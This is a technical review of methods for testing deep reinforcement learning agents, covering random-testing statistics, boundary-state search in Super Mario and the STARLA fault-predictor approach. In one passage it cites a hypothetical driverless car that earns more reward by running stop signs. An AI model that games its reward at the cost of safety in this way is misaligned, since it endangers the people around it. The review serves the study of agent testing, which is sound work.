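# Systematic testing of reinforcement learning agents: critical scenarios and model-based test selection

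## What it means to test a trained policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have trained agents this way to play video games, control robots and drive simulated cars. In deep reinforcement learning, the usual form today, a neural network encodes the learned behaviour, and nobody can tell from its weights what the agent will do in a situation it has not yet met. Developers therefore test the trained agent by running it in chosen situations, nearly always in a simulator, and checking the outcome.

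Developers usually test an agent in a batch of random situations. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, argue that such situations seldom expose a failure, so a developer who sees none may overrate the agent and deploy an unsafe one. They add that each run takes simulator time, so adding more runs soon requires a lot of computation. Research on choosing the situations deliberately has grown quickly. Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed (2026), in *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, reviewed 49 studies from between 2013 and May 2025, and 57% of them were from 2023 and 2024.

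### A robot on slippery ice

Farama Foundation's *Frozen Lake*, a small standard exercise, has all the ingredients. A robot starts in the top left corner of a grid and must reach the bottom right corner without falling into a hole (S is the start, F frozen ice, H a hole, G the goal):

```
S F F F
F H F H
F F F H
H F F G
```

The state is the square the robot is on. The four actions are left, down, right and up. Because the ice is slippery, the robot moves in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and in each of the two perpendicular directions with probability 1/3. A move against the edge of the grid leaves it where it is. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and everything else, including a fall, earns 0. An episode ends at the goal, in a hole or after 100 steps.

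A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such an environment formally as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function P(s, a, s′), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. On this grid, it is a table of eleven arrows, one for each square from which the robot still has to move. No such table could exist for a car with a camera, so a neural network takes its place. One run of the policy produces a trace ⟨s₀, a₁, r₁, s₁, …⟩ of states, actions and rewards. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum Σ γᵗrₜ, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

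### Test cases, failures and faults

A test case fixes everything the tester controls before the agent's first action. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a pair x = (s₀, key): a start state, and a key that settles every pseudo-random draw the simulator will make. On the ice, the key decides in advance at which steps the robot will slip and to which side. Running policy π on x gives one trace, exec(x, π), and the oracle turns that trace into a verdict:

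O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π)), with 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure.

TC is the testing criterion, for example "the robot entered a hole". In larger environments, the start state is a full configuration. In Biagiola and Tonella's parking task, the configuration specifies the car's position and heading, which of the twenty spaces are occupied, and the target space.

A failure is a bad outcome that the oracle detects in an episode. The reward is a poor substitute for the oracle. On the ice, a policy that presses "up" in every square never leaves the top row, because its slips only carry it sideways, so it never falls. It scores 0 in every episode, the same as a policy that walks straight into the nearest hole. It is more dangerous when unsafe behaviour earns extra reward. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) gives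 the example of a driverless car that collects more reward by running stop signs and arriving sooner.

Zolfagharian and colleagues define a fault as a problem in the policy that may lead to failure during execution. The number of failures is a weak guide to the number of faults, partly because one fault can cause many failures. In the square directly below the start, which has a hole on its right, pressing "left" is safe because the robot stays put or slides up or down along the edge, but pressing "up" sends it into the hole one time in three. A policy with the wrong arrow in that square has one fault, which will cause failures in many episodes that otherwise have little in common. Similar failures can also come from different faults. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that a car may hit the same obstacle from two slightly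 different starting positions, once because it misjudged the situation and once because it reacted too slowly.

Some failures are not evidence of a flaw in the policy, because no policy could have passed the test. For example, no driver can park in a space that another vehicle already fills. Betten and colleagues call a test solvable if some sequence of actions passes it, and Biagiola and Tonella rely on the environment's developers to write constraints that exclude unsolvable configurations. When such constraints are hard to write, testers need another way to show that a failure was avoidable, such as running a second policy from the same configuration.

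Randomness also makes it harder to say whether a failure was avoidable. Consider the square in the second row with a hole on either side. The lowest immediate risk available there is 1/3, which the robot gets by pressing "left" or "right". Suppose it presses "left", the key contains no slip at that step, and it falls. With the same key, "up" would have been safe, so the test counts as solvable. But "left" was the better choice for anyone who didn't know the key in advance, because "up" normally carries a risk of 2/3. A solvable test therefore shows that another course of action would have worked, but not necessarily that the policy was wrong.

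"Critical" has two uses in this literature. For Biagiola and Tonella, a configuration is critical when the agent under test is likely to fail in it, so the label depends on the agent. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler and colleagues, 2022) looks for states where the choice of action affects whether the agent stays safe, and defines them without reference to any particular agent. It calls a state bad if every policy starting there ends in an unsafe state with probability 1. A boundary state is not bad itself but has at least one action that can lead to a bad state. The square below the start is a boundary state because one wrong action can put the robot in the hole. An agent that has learned to press "left" there is in no danger, so the square is not critical for it in Biagiola and Tonella's sense.

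### Why a policy is harder to test than an ordinary program

A trained policy is harder to test than a function that sorts a list. The policy may give different outputs for the same input, and no one can check at once whether an output is correct, as they can by looking at whether a list is in order.

In a random environment, the same policy from the same start may reach the goal in one run and fall in the next. Betten and colleagues control this randomness through the key. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, likewise run all their tests under one fixed random seed. This makes every failure reproducible, but a pass covers only one sequence of random outcomes. Tappler and colleagues instead run each test several times and average the results, which takes more computation but comes closer to what a user of the agent would want to know.

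Mistakes also show up late. The robot can go down the left side of the grid, or along the top and then down between the two holes. It commits to a route in its first few moves. If it chose the worse one, the fall comes several steps later, perhaps right after a sensible action, so the last action before a failure is a poor place to look for the fault.

Testing an agent also requires an oracle, a way to decide whether the agent did what it should have done. This is difficult for ordinary software too, and *Deep Learning-based Software Engineering* (2024) lists a generic oracle, one that could decide whether any program works, as an open problem. But a programmer usually has at least a specification for the function being tested. In reinforcement learning, nobody has labelled the correct action in each state, and training would be largely unnecessary if somebody could. According to *Fuzzy Logic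 Guided Reward Function Variation* (2024), human judgement was still the main oracle for reinforcement learning programs. Automated methods mostly check for a plainly bad event such as a fall, a collision or a timeout. This is workable, but it misses bad decisions that happen not to cause such an event. For example, a robot that presses "up" below the start avoids failure two times in three, and the oracle records a pass each time it does.

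### How many random episodes are enough

A good average reward can hide rare failures. In Cart Pole, a task in which the agent pushes a cart left and right to balance a pole on it, the agent earns one point per step and passes at 500. Lin and colleagues tested a well-trained agent on 100,000 random configurations and found 226 failures. Even if each failure had scored zero, the average would have dropped only from 500 to 498.9. The reward also does little to guide a search for failures, because every successful episode scores exactly 500, however close the agent came to failing. Three reward-guided methods in their comparison needed on average between about 1,600 and 2,350 tests to find a first failure in Cart Pole, while random testing needed 491.5. Reward is more informative in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley and loses a point at every step, so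 a slow success scores lower than a quick one. There, MDPFuzz, one of the three methods, found its first failure after 96 tests, compared with 2,177 for random testing.

How long random testing takes follows from a short calculation. If an event has probability p in each independent trial, the chance of not seeing it in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To see it at least once with confidence c, that chance must fall to 1 − c, which gives

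n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p).

Tappler and colleagues use this formula to decide how often their search should repeat an action to learn where it can lead. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, it gives 22 repetitions. They take this to cover all possible next states with probability c, which is slightly too generous because the formula applies to a single given outcome. On the ice, eight repetitions have a better than 95% chance of producing any particular one of the three possible moves, but only an 88% chance of producing all three. The tester needs eleven repetitions for at least a 95% chance of seeing all three.

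An agent that fails once in 10,000 episodes has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting through 1,000 random episodes without a failure. A tester needs about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The agents in Lin and colleagues' study failed more often than that, but 1,000 tests would still have been an unreliable check on them. The last two columns of the table below apply the formula to those agents' measured failure rates. Lunar Lander simulates a moon landing, and Humanoid simulates a walking robot with 17 joints.

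| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Mean random tests to first failure | Chance that 1,000 tests all pass | Tests for a 95% chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 226 | 491.5 | 10% | about 1,320 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 532.8 | 19% | about 1,830 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 1,261.3 | 33% | about 2,670 |
| Mountain Car | 56 | 2,177.1 | 57% | about 5,350 |

How long 30,000 episodes take depends on the simulator. Kang and colleagues ran about 2,400 random tests in twelve hours with CARLA, a detailed driving simulator, or about one every 18 seconds. At that speed, running 30,000 episodes would take more than six days for one version of one agent.

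The same calculation also gives an upper limit on the failure rate p of an agent that has completed n runs without a failure. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% confidence limit of very nearly 3/n when p is small. A thousand runs without a failure therefore support the claim that the agent fails less than once in 333 episodes, and 30,000 support the claim that it fails less than once in 10,000. The rule is familiar in medicine, where *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommended it to surgeons who were reporting zero mortality in their series of operations.

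The bound depends on assumptions that are easy to violate when testing agents. The runs must be independent draws from the distribution of configurations the agent will meet in use. Repeats of one configuration under one key therefore count as a single run, and tests on dry roads give no bound for rain. The policy in use must be the same as the one tested. The oracle must catch every failure; *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives the rule for samples above 30, sets a similar requirement for drug trials, starting with how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. Finally, the policy must not have been chosen because it passed. If twenty candidates each fail in 0.3% of episodes, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes 1,000 runs without a failure.

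### Finding failures, estimating their rate, proving their absence

Testers have different aims, and results that serve one aim are often of little use for another. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls the search for any failure falsification. In this search, the tester may use any method to reach the difficult cases. Lin and colleagues' method spreads its tests evenly but starts with the configurations that look hardest, such as a pole that is already tilting and moving fast. It found the first Cart Pole failure after 63 tests on average. Treating that as a failure rate of one in 63 would give about seven times the true rate.

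Estimating the failure rate requires a stated distribution of configurations and a known probability for each draw. Random testing meets both requirements automatically, but it is slow. Importance sampling draws hard cases more often, then weights them down to correct for it. This is meant to be as fast as a search while still producing an estimate. Corso and colleagues single out the failure probability as the quantity that matters for acceptance and certification. They also describe an intermediate aim, finding the most likely failure, which helps a developer decide what to repair first. A search that finds no failures does not provide a failure rate, and the 3/n bound does not apply because the configurations did not come from the distribution of use.

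Proving that failures cannot happen requires reasoning about all possible episodes at once. This is easy for the policy that always presses "up". From each square of the top row, all three possible moves end in the top row, which has no holes, so the robot never falls. Test runs alone could not prove this, however many were made. For a deep network in a large environment, such a proof is usually infeasible. Corso and colleagues say that the complexity of autonomous systems often rules out formal verification, and Tappler and colleagues judged in 2022 that methods for verifying trained networks could not yet handle networks of industrial size. Probabilistic model checking, which computes exact probabilities of reaching a failure from an MDP, works when the MDP is known and small enough, and its guarantee holds only to the extent that the MDP matches the real environment.

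### What the tester has access to

At minimum, a tester has a simulator and can set a configuration, run the agent and read the verdict. Zolfagharian and colleagues call this black-box testing. Random testing needs only this access. Other black-box methods also record the states and rewards during each run, and some record the actions too, so a tester who receives only verdicts from a supplier cannot use these methods.

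Training logs also provide labelled examples without extra runs, because an agent fails often while it learns, usually in randomly varied configurations, and the log records which ones it failed in. Zolfagharian and colleagues use the term data-box testing for methods that need access only to the training data, and argue that testers often have these data when they cannot inspect the agent's internals. The labels can be out of date, because an earlier version of the agent produced them and the finished agent may handle the same configuration without trouble. *DreamTest* (2026), which predicts failures from such logs, runs the final agent on each configuration before counting a failure.

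White-box testing uses the network's internals, for instance to calculate which small change in an observation would most disturb the agent's choice. A supplier who considers the network proprietary will not allow access to the internals, and Kang and colleagues note that the adversarial methods that need this access tend to be slow.

An explicit model of the environment is separate from all of these because it describes the world the agent acts in. It gives the probability of each outcome of an action, whereas a simulator only lets the tester sample outcomes. *Frozen Lake* comes with both, which is why the risk of each arrow could be calculated above without running any episodes. Most environments of practical interest come with only a simulator, so a tester who wants the probabilities has to build a model by hand or learn one from recorded runs.

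## Super Mario: tests built around states the agent can still escape

Random episodes mostly pass through situations in which little can go wrong. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) proposes finding the dangerous situations beforehand, without involving the agent. A plain search program first plays through the environment. Wherever the search hit a dead end but found another way forward, the tester later places a trained agent to see whether it also gets through.

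They tried this on the Nintendo game *Super Mario Bros.* The player steers Mario to the right through a level and loses a life by falling into a pit or running into an enemy.

### Unsafe, bad and boundary states

An unsafe state is a safety violation that ends the episode, which in Super Mario means losing a life. Mario is in a bad state when he is halfway down a pit, because he is still alive but no policy can save him. He is in a boundary state at the edge of the pit, because he can either jump across or run straight in.

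Every agent fails a test that starts in a bad state, so such a test cannot distinguish good agents from poor ones. In this section, "critical" states are boundary states, where the agent's choice still matters.

Escape is not always certain, though. A state counts as bad only if failure is certain, so a state where even the best policy fails 99 times in 100 does not count as bad. On the ice, a robot that starts between the two holes and falls on its first step in a third of its tests has done as well as possible.

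### How the search finds them

A depth-first search follows one path as far as it goes and, at a dead end, returns to the latest state where it still has something to try. In this case it works as follows:

1. In the current state, run the first action on the list several times in the simulator, to see where it can lead.
2. Whenever a run ends in a state that the search has not visited before, continue from that state.
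3. If the new state is unsafe, go back.
4. When no action from a state has led to the goal, mark the state as explored and go back to the one before it.
5. Stop on reaching the goal.

The reference trace consists of the visited states that the search did not mark as explored. It is a complete solution of the task, though not necessarily a good one. A state on this trace is a boundary state if the search went from it into an explored state.

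Tappler and colleagues give a small example with two actions, a and b, and number the states in the order the search reaches them. Action a leads from s0 to s1 and from s1 to s2, but the search finds no path to the goal from s2, s3, s4 or s5. It then takes b from s1 to s6 and a from s6 to s7. After two more dead ends, s8 and s9, it takes b from s7 to the goal, s10.

```
s0 --a--> s1 --b--> s6 --a--> s7 --b--> s10 (goal)
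          |                   |
     dead ends:          dead ends:
   s2, s3, s4, s5          s8, s9
```

The reference trace is s0, s1, s6, s7, s10, and the boundary states are s1 and s7.

The search may have missed a boundary state at s6. The first action it tried there happened to work, so it never tried b. If b is fatal in s6, then s6 is also a boundary state. If the search tried actions in a different order, it could find other boundary states or a different reference trace.

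The search can also wrongly label a state as a boundary state. It never enters a state twice, so it abandons any state that leads only to states it has already visited. The top right corner on the ice has a hole below it and a visited square to its left. A search that reaches this corner along the top row marks it as explored. If it then reaches the goal by going down between the holes, it labels the square next to the corner as a boundary state. But a robot in the corner can press "up" forever without falling, so the corner is not bad, and the square next to it has no bad neighbour.

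In Mario, the search used only two moves, running and jumping to the right, which are enough to finish most levels. A state that the search abandoned may be harmless for a player who can also slow down or turn back. The simple and interval tests never start an agent in an abandoned state, so they miss some states that would have been good tests for an agent with more moves. All the agents under test could make the same two moves, so each could escape any boundary state by following the reference trace. A failure there is therefore avoidable, as long as the game responds the same way each time. Kang and colleagues need a second trained policy to show that a failure is avoidable.

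For step 1, the repetition formula introduced earlier gives 22 runs, enough for 90% confidence of seeing one particular outcome of probability 0.1. If the search depends on ten such independent outcomes, the probability of seeing all ten is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰). The search may then miss an escape and wrongly treat a state as inescapable, or miss a fatal slip and treat a dangerous action as safe. A modest number of extra repetitions would fix this: 44 runs give 90% confidence for all ten outcomes together, and 87 do so for a thousand. The harder problem is that the formula requires the smallest probability in the environment, which a tester with only a simulator has to guess.

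### Turning boundary states into tests

A test case is a list of actions. The tester replays them from the start of the level, then hands control to the agent for a fixed number of steps. The test fails if the agent reaches an unsafe state within those steps.

The simple suite contains one test per boundary state, which follows the reference trace to that state and then hands control to the agent. The interval suite adds tests that hand over a few steps earlier or later, much as programmers test the values next to a limit as well as the limit itself. Programmers normally test both sides of a limit, but here the far side consists of lost positions, so all the interval tests stay on the reference trace. The action-coverage suite goes back k steps from the boundary state and tries every sequence of k actions before handing over, which gives |A|ᵏ tests per boundary state when there are |A| actions.

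Applied to the small example, the definitions give these tests:

| Suite | Replayed actions for s1 | Replayed actions for s7 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | a | aba |
| Interval, one step either way | none; a; ab | ab; aba; abab |
| Action coverage, k = 1 | a; b | aba; abb |
| Action coverage, k = 2 | (too close to the start) | aaa; aab; aba; abb |

The tester discards "abab" because it ends at the goal and leaves the agent nothing to do. Action coverage with k = 1 fills part of that gap by trying b in s0 and s6, the two actions the search skipped. With k = 2, the sequences "aaa" and "aab" pass through s2, where the search found only dead ends, so the agent may take over when it has already lost. A failure there reflects the replayed actions more than the agent's skill. An average over this suite mixes such failures with ones the agent could have avoided.

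Replay also depends on the same actions leading to the same state. On the ice they rarely do, and a recorded path of four moves comes out the same way once in 81 attempts. Even if only 1% of steps went differently, a replay of 100 actions would stay on course 37% of the time. The agent would then often take over in a different state, which may be harmless, and could pass the test without facing the intended danger. Tappler and colleagues discard a test if its replay consistently ends the episode, but this does not catch replays that lead to a harmless state.

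Betten and colleagues use pairs of start state and key as test cases, which avoids the problem but requires a simulator that can load a saved state. In Mario, the tester would also have to save the last few frames, since the agents see four frames at a time to detect motion.

### What the Mario agents did in 2022

The agents came from a public programming tutorial and used double deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the return of each action and the agent picks the one with the highest estimate. Tappler and colleagues trained three versions with different moves. The "2-moves" agent could run fast and jump to the right. The "basic" agent could also run slowly in both directions. The "right-complex" agent could not run left, but it could press up and down and had the most actions. Training for 80,000 episodes took several days on a computing cluster, while the search took a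 few minutes on a laptop. The team ran each test 10 times and gave the agent 40 steps.

Every agent failed tests in every suite. On the simple suite, the right-complex agent failed about 38% of its tests and the 2-moves agent 10%. Failures were least common at the early boundary states, which the agents had encountered most often in training. The interval suite found failures at the third and fourth boundary states that the simple suite missed, so moving the starting point by a few steps can expose new failures.

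The group trained separate versions of all three agents for the game's second level, and these did considerably worse than the first-level versions. The 2-moves agent was again the safest, but even it failed nearly every time at several boundary states, although the reference trace shows a way through using only that agent's two moves.

These percentages count every boundary state equally, whether or not the agent would reach it by itself, so they are not failure rates in normal play. The comparison may also favour the 2-moves agent, because the replayed actions are its own moves. The right-complex agent may take over at a speed or position that it seldom reaches in its own play. A follow-up by Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, gave its Mario agents the same two moves as the search. This removes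 the possible bias but also rules out comparing action sets.

With only ten repetitions, an agent that fails a test one time in ten still has a 35% chance of passing every run. Something similar happened in an additional experiment, where the simple suite found a failure at the eleventh boundary state but a larger suite containing the same test did not. An agent may also reach the next boundary state within the 40 steps and fail there, so the failure is counted at the wrong one. The 2024 tests therefore stop before the next boundary state.

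The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison with random testing. The 2022 experiments don't include one, and Kang and colleagues did not include the method among the five they compared in 2026. The boundary states clearly expose failures, but these studies don't show how many more failures they expose than random starting points would.

### Does a high score mean a safe agent?

The agents earned up to 5 points per step for moving right, lost points as time passed, and lost 25 for dying. Tappler and colleagues found that agents with higher mean rewards tended to fail less often, with a correlation of -0.7 between mean reward and failure frequency across all agents, test suites and four stages of training. A linear relation with reward therefore accounts for about half of the variation in failure frequency (0.7² = 0.49).

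Some of that relation is built in, because an agent that dies loses 25 points and can't earn any more. There was also a clear exception: the basic agent was the safest of the agents trained for only 20,000 episodes, even though it earned the least reward. It could turn back, and an agent that stays in front of a pit for 40 steps passes the test, much like the robot that never leaves the top row of the ice. This may not fully explain the exception, but it is a reason to consider failure frequency and reward together.

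The group suspected from the right-complex agent's 38% that the penalty for dying was too small. Their discount factor of 0.9 may be partly responsible, because it reduces a penalty of 25 that is 20 steps away to about 3, less than the agent can earn with a single step to the right.

They also trained agents with a sparser reward: 10 points for each of five segments of the level, 10 for a power-up, 1 for a defeated enemy, and the same 25-point penalty, which was now larger relative to the rewards. They expected this to make the agents safer. After 20,000 episodes, the sparse reward had made the agents less safe in all but one of the comparisons. However, the right-complex agent now behaved safely at the twelfth boundary state, where its counterpart with the normal reward had failed, an improvement that a single average would have hidden.

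### Fuzz traces as a standard of performance

An agent can survive and still play badly, so Tappler and colleagues measured how well the agents play from unfamiliar positions. For this they needed many such positions and some idea of a good score from each, and they got both by fuzzing the reference trace.

They used a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the fittest earlier ones. It starts with the actions of the reference trace and produces 50 generations of 50 traces each. One time in four, it joins the beginning of one parent to the end of another. Otherwise it takes a single parent and inserts, removes, changes or appends a block of 1 to 15 actions. After each such change it stops with probability 0.2, so a mutated trace goes through five changes on average. The fitness of a trace is

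F = 2·fc + 1.5·r_pos + (1 − |r_neg|),

where r_pos is the positive reward, mainly for progress, r_neg is the negative reward, mainly for time, and fc measures how many new states the trace visits. All three terms are scaled by the highest value in the generation. The weight of 2 on coverage pushes the algorithm to explore. At the end, the fittest trace of each generation goes into the test set.

The printed formula for fc contains an error. Its numerator is |Cov_ppop \ Cov(τ)|, where Cov_ppop is the set of states that earlier generations visited and Cov(τ) is the set that this trace visits. The backslash means "without", so the expression counts the old states that the trace did not visit. The text describes the numerator as the number of newly visited states, which would be |Cov(τ) \ Cov_ppop|.

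Suppose earlier generations visited 100 states. A trace that revisits 50 of them and finds 10 new ones should score 10 before scaling, but the printed formula gives it 50. A trace that dies after three familiar states should score 0 but gets 97, so using the formula as printed would reward early deaths. This is probably only a notation error, because Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, who reuse the method, again describe the term as the number of new states.

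For the performance test, the tester picks ten of the resulting fuzz traces at random and replays the first 20 actions of each. From there, the agent plays to the end of the episode ten times, and the rest of the fuzz trace runs ten times for comparison. The tester averages the total rewards separately for the agent and the fuzz traces, then repeats the procedure with the first 40 actions, the first 60, and so on.

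Only the 2-moves agent with 80,000 episodes of training beat the fuzz traces from early positions in the first level. No agent came close with 20,000 episodes of training, and the basic agent hardly improved with more. On the second level, the agents trailed the fuzz traces until late in the level.

The late catching-up means little, because by then the replayed actions have already carried the agent past several of the dangers, and the two runs share most of their reward. The comparison is most informative when the agent loses, since a fixed list of actions that scores higher from the same position proves that a better result was possible. An agent that wins has only beaten a sequence that cannot react to anything, which would be even easier in a more random environment.

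### Objections, and a test of one of them

Zolfagharian and colleagues developed STARLA, which uses a learned fault predictor to search for failing episodes. Among other objections to the Mario method, they argue that it works only for agents with a stochastic policy, meaning one that chooses actions partly at random. This seems mistaken, because the search doesn't use the agent and the 2022 definitions assume a deterministic policy.

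However, a deterministic agent in a perfectly repeatable game plays the same 40 steps every time, so ten repetitions amount to one observation. The simple suite then has only one distinct test per boundary state, and the 2024 suites had 31 boundary states for the third level and 16 for the fourth. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues therefore replace the agent's action with a random one 1% of the time, which affects about a third of the 40-step runs. This also puts agents that pass close to danger at a disadvantage, which is reasonable if real actions sometimes fail.

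The objection that the search takes a lot of computation is fair. It may have to repeat every action in every state it visits, so at 22 repetitions it needs up to 44 runs per state with two actions and 110 with five. The computation needed for action coverage grows even faster. On the second level, the right-complex agent's suite with k = 2 did not finish in time for publication. Limiting the search to two actions reduces the computation, but the search then gives up on states that the agent might have escaped with other actions.

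Zolfagharian and colleagues also doubt that a tester can easily find a reference trace. It was easy in the 2024 Mario experiments, where the search took between 8 seconds and about two and a half minutes per level. It would be much harder for a walking robot, whose actions are joint forces rather than choices from a short list. The 2022 paper suggests starting from a human demonstration where one exists. A demonstration is enough for fuzzing, but a recording of a successful run contains no dead ends, so it does not reveal boundary states.

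Their most serious objection is that a single route through the environment does not pass every danger. The 2024 experiments are a good test of this, because Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues used the failed tests to repair the agents. They collected the parts of the fuzz traces that pass safely near each failure, retrained the agent on a gradually increasing share of them, and ran the tests again. On the third level, the first round of repair cut the failure rate to nearly zero. Rewards stayed low, however, because the agents now died at a point in the level that the suite did not cover, a problem the test results alone would not have shown.

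The researchers noticed the problem from the rewards and added fuzz traces from around that point. After a second round, the agents scored well and still passed nearly all the tests. On the fourth level, the first round fixed most of the original failures but caused new ones elsewhere, and overall safety got worse. After the second round, one test still failed in three of five runs. Simply training the original agents for another 15,000 episodes did not make them safer on either level.

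Two members of the group later extended the objection. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) write that passing search-based tests gives no assurance that an agent is safe, because the tests lack a proper notion of coverage. Their alternative ranks every state by how much the agent's decision there matters, which requires a full model of the environment.

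## STARLA: searching for faulty episodes with a learned fault predictor

STARLA (Search-based Testing Approach for Reinforcement Learning Agents) starts from the agent's own episodes, whereas *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* takes its boundary states from a single route that a search program found without the agent. Zolfagharian and colleagues released STARLA as a preprint in 2022 and published it in a journal in 2023. The method cuts up recorded episodes and joins the pieces into new ones. A classifier then estimates which of these would end in failure, and the tester runs the most promising ones at the end. The classifier takes a whole episode as input, while the surrogate models of Biagiola and Tonella take only the configuration.

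### Functional faults and reward faults

Zolfagharian and colleagues distinguish two kinds of fault. A functional fault occurs when the agent's action leads to an unsafe state, as when the car runs stop signs. A reward fault occurs when an episode's total reward falls below a chosen threshold, as when the car arrives an hour late. In their running example, a car on a highway gains a point for every time step above 60 miles per hour and loses one for every step below. If it drives at 25 the whole way, it has a reward fault even though it doesn't hit anything. The robot that always presses "up" on the ice is a similar case.

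STARLA searches only for functional faults and counts every episode that reaches an unsafe state as one. In the terms used so far, such episodes are failures, not faults.

### Learning to recognise a failing episode

The tester first runs the agent from random starting states and records the episodes. Because these may contain few failures, the tester adds episodes from the agent's training. The chance of drawing a training episode rises in proportion to its position in the training sequence, so most of those drawn come from late in training, when the agent behaved more like the final one. This gave 2,111 episodes for Cart Pole, including 733 failures, and 2,260 for Mountain Car, including 456 failures.

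The Cart Pole episodes contain about 250,000 different states, far too many for a classifier to learn anything about each. STARLA therefore merges states that look alike to the agent. With Q(s, a) as the value (estimated return) that the network gives action a in state s, two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same abstract state if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up and d sets how coarse the grouping is. Each episode then becomes a row of ones and zeros that records which abstract states it visited, without their order or frequency. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, learns from 70% of the rows to predict failure. Its accuracy on the other 30% depends heavily on d, as the Cart Pole figures show:

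| d | Abstract states | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 195,073 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 15,206 | 92% |
| 1 | 1,035 | 97% |
| 10 | 48 | 79% |
| 100 | 4 | 77% |

A classifier that always predicted "no failure" would be right for 65% of these episodes, so the classifier learned nothing from the finest grouping. In Mountain Car, accuracy was 99% over a wide range of d and still 93% with only nine abstract states. The researchers chose d = 1 for Cart Pole and d = 500 for Mountain Car.

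### Breeding new episodes

A genetic algorithm then tries to minimise three quantities for each episode e:

- f₁(e), the total reward;
- f₂(e) = 1 − the predicted probability of failure;
- f₃(e), the average gap between the probabilities of the agent's first and second choice of action.

The third measure steers the search towards episodes in which the agent was nearly undecided, because a small change there could alter what it does. Selection favours the episodes that score best on each measure separately, rather than those that compromise between measures. An archive keeps every episode that passes at least one threshold, such as a predicted failure probability of 95%. The search runs for at most ten generations.

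The reward measure may not guide the search toward failures in Cart Pole, where a low reward only means that the episode was short, possibly because the pole fell, which this study does not count as a failure. In Mountain Car, the failure itself brings the lowest possible reward. The experiments do not show how much each measure contributes.

Crossover, the main way of making new episodes, works as follows. Suppose that episode P stays on the track and episode M ends with the cart running off the right-hand side:

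```
P:  p1  p2  p3  p4  p5     (stays on the track)
M:  m1  m2  m3  m4         (runs off the track)
```

STARLA picks p3 at random as the place to cut and looks for a state in another episode that belongs to the same abstract state. Say the cart is 1.0 units right of centre in p3, with values of 41.2 for pushing left and 41.7 for pushing right. In m2 it is at 1.4, with values of 41.6 and 41.9. With d = 1, all four values round up to 42, so the states match and the episodes swap tails:

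```
New episode 1:  p1  p2  m2  m3  m4
New episode 2:  m1  p3  p4  p5
```

The first one looks like a failure because it contains the last states of M. But it also contains a jump, since the action in p2 took the cart to 1.0 and the new episode continues from 1.4. STARLA does not run the result of a crossover during the search, so it does not check then whether the join is possible.

Mutation slightly changes one state in an episode and runs the agent from there. In Cart Pole, it changes the cart's position or velocity, or the pole's angle. For an agent with a camera, it could change the brightness or weather, or add specks of dust to the lens. Each search ran only about 130 mutated episodes.

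### How many failures it found

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested two deep Q-learning agents. The Cart Pole agent kept the pole up for 124 of 200 steps on average, and it failed if the cart moved more than 2.4 units from the centre. The Mountain Car agent failed if the car crossed the left edge of a modified course. The team ran STARLA 20 times per task and compared its average number of failures with that of random testing over the same number of executed episodes. They made this comparison twice. The first excluded STARLA's initial random episodes from the episode total, as if a supplier had provided them. The second included 1,500 such episodes in the total and counted their failures.

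| Task | Initial episodes | Episodes run | Failures with STARLA | Failures with random testing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 | 32% |
| Cart Pole | counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 | 25% |
| Mountain Car | free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 | 19% |
| Mountain Car | counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 | 11% |

The baseline was 100 samples drawn with replacement from a pool of random episodes. A Mann-Whitney U test, which compares the rankings of two sets of results, gave p-values far below 0.01 in all four comparisons. Luck is an unlikely explanation because, at these failure rates, the number of failures in a random sample of the smaller size would typically vary by only about 35 in Cart Pole and 18 in Mountain Car. The rows with counted episodes are not separate confirmation, though, because they add roughly the same number of random failures to both sides of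 the comparison.

STARLA modestly raised the share of executed episodes that failed, from 33% to 44% in Cart Pole and from 13% to 16% in Mountain Car. A search took an average of 89 minutes for Cart Pole and 65 for Mountain Car. Zolfagharian and colleagues concede that random testing might find more failures where simulation is fast.

### What happens when the new episodes run

On average, each search flagged 5,313 episodes as faulty in Cart Pole and 2,809 in Mountain Car. Even if all the confirmed failures were among these, execution did not confirm at least 55% of the flagged episodes in Cart Pole and 83% in Mountain Car. In Mountain Car, this means at most 17% were confirmed, little better than the 13% failure rate of random testing, although the classifier was 99% accurate on real episodes.

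The likely reason is that a recorded episode includes its ending. A classifier can recognise a failure from the states just before the edge of the track, and crossover can attach those states to any matching beginning. The search then favours these combined episodes whether or not the agent could get from one part to the other.

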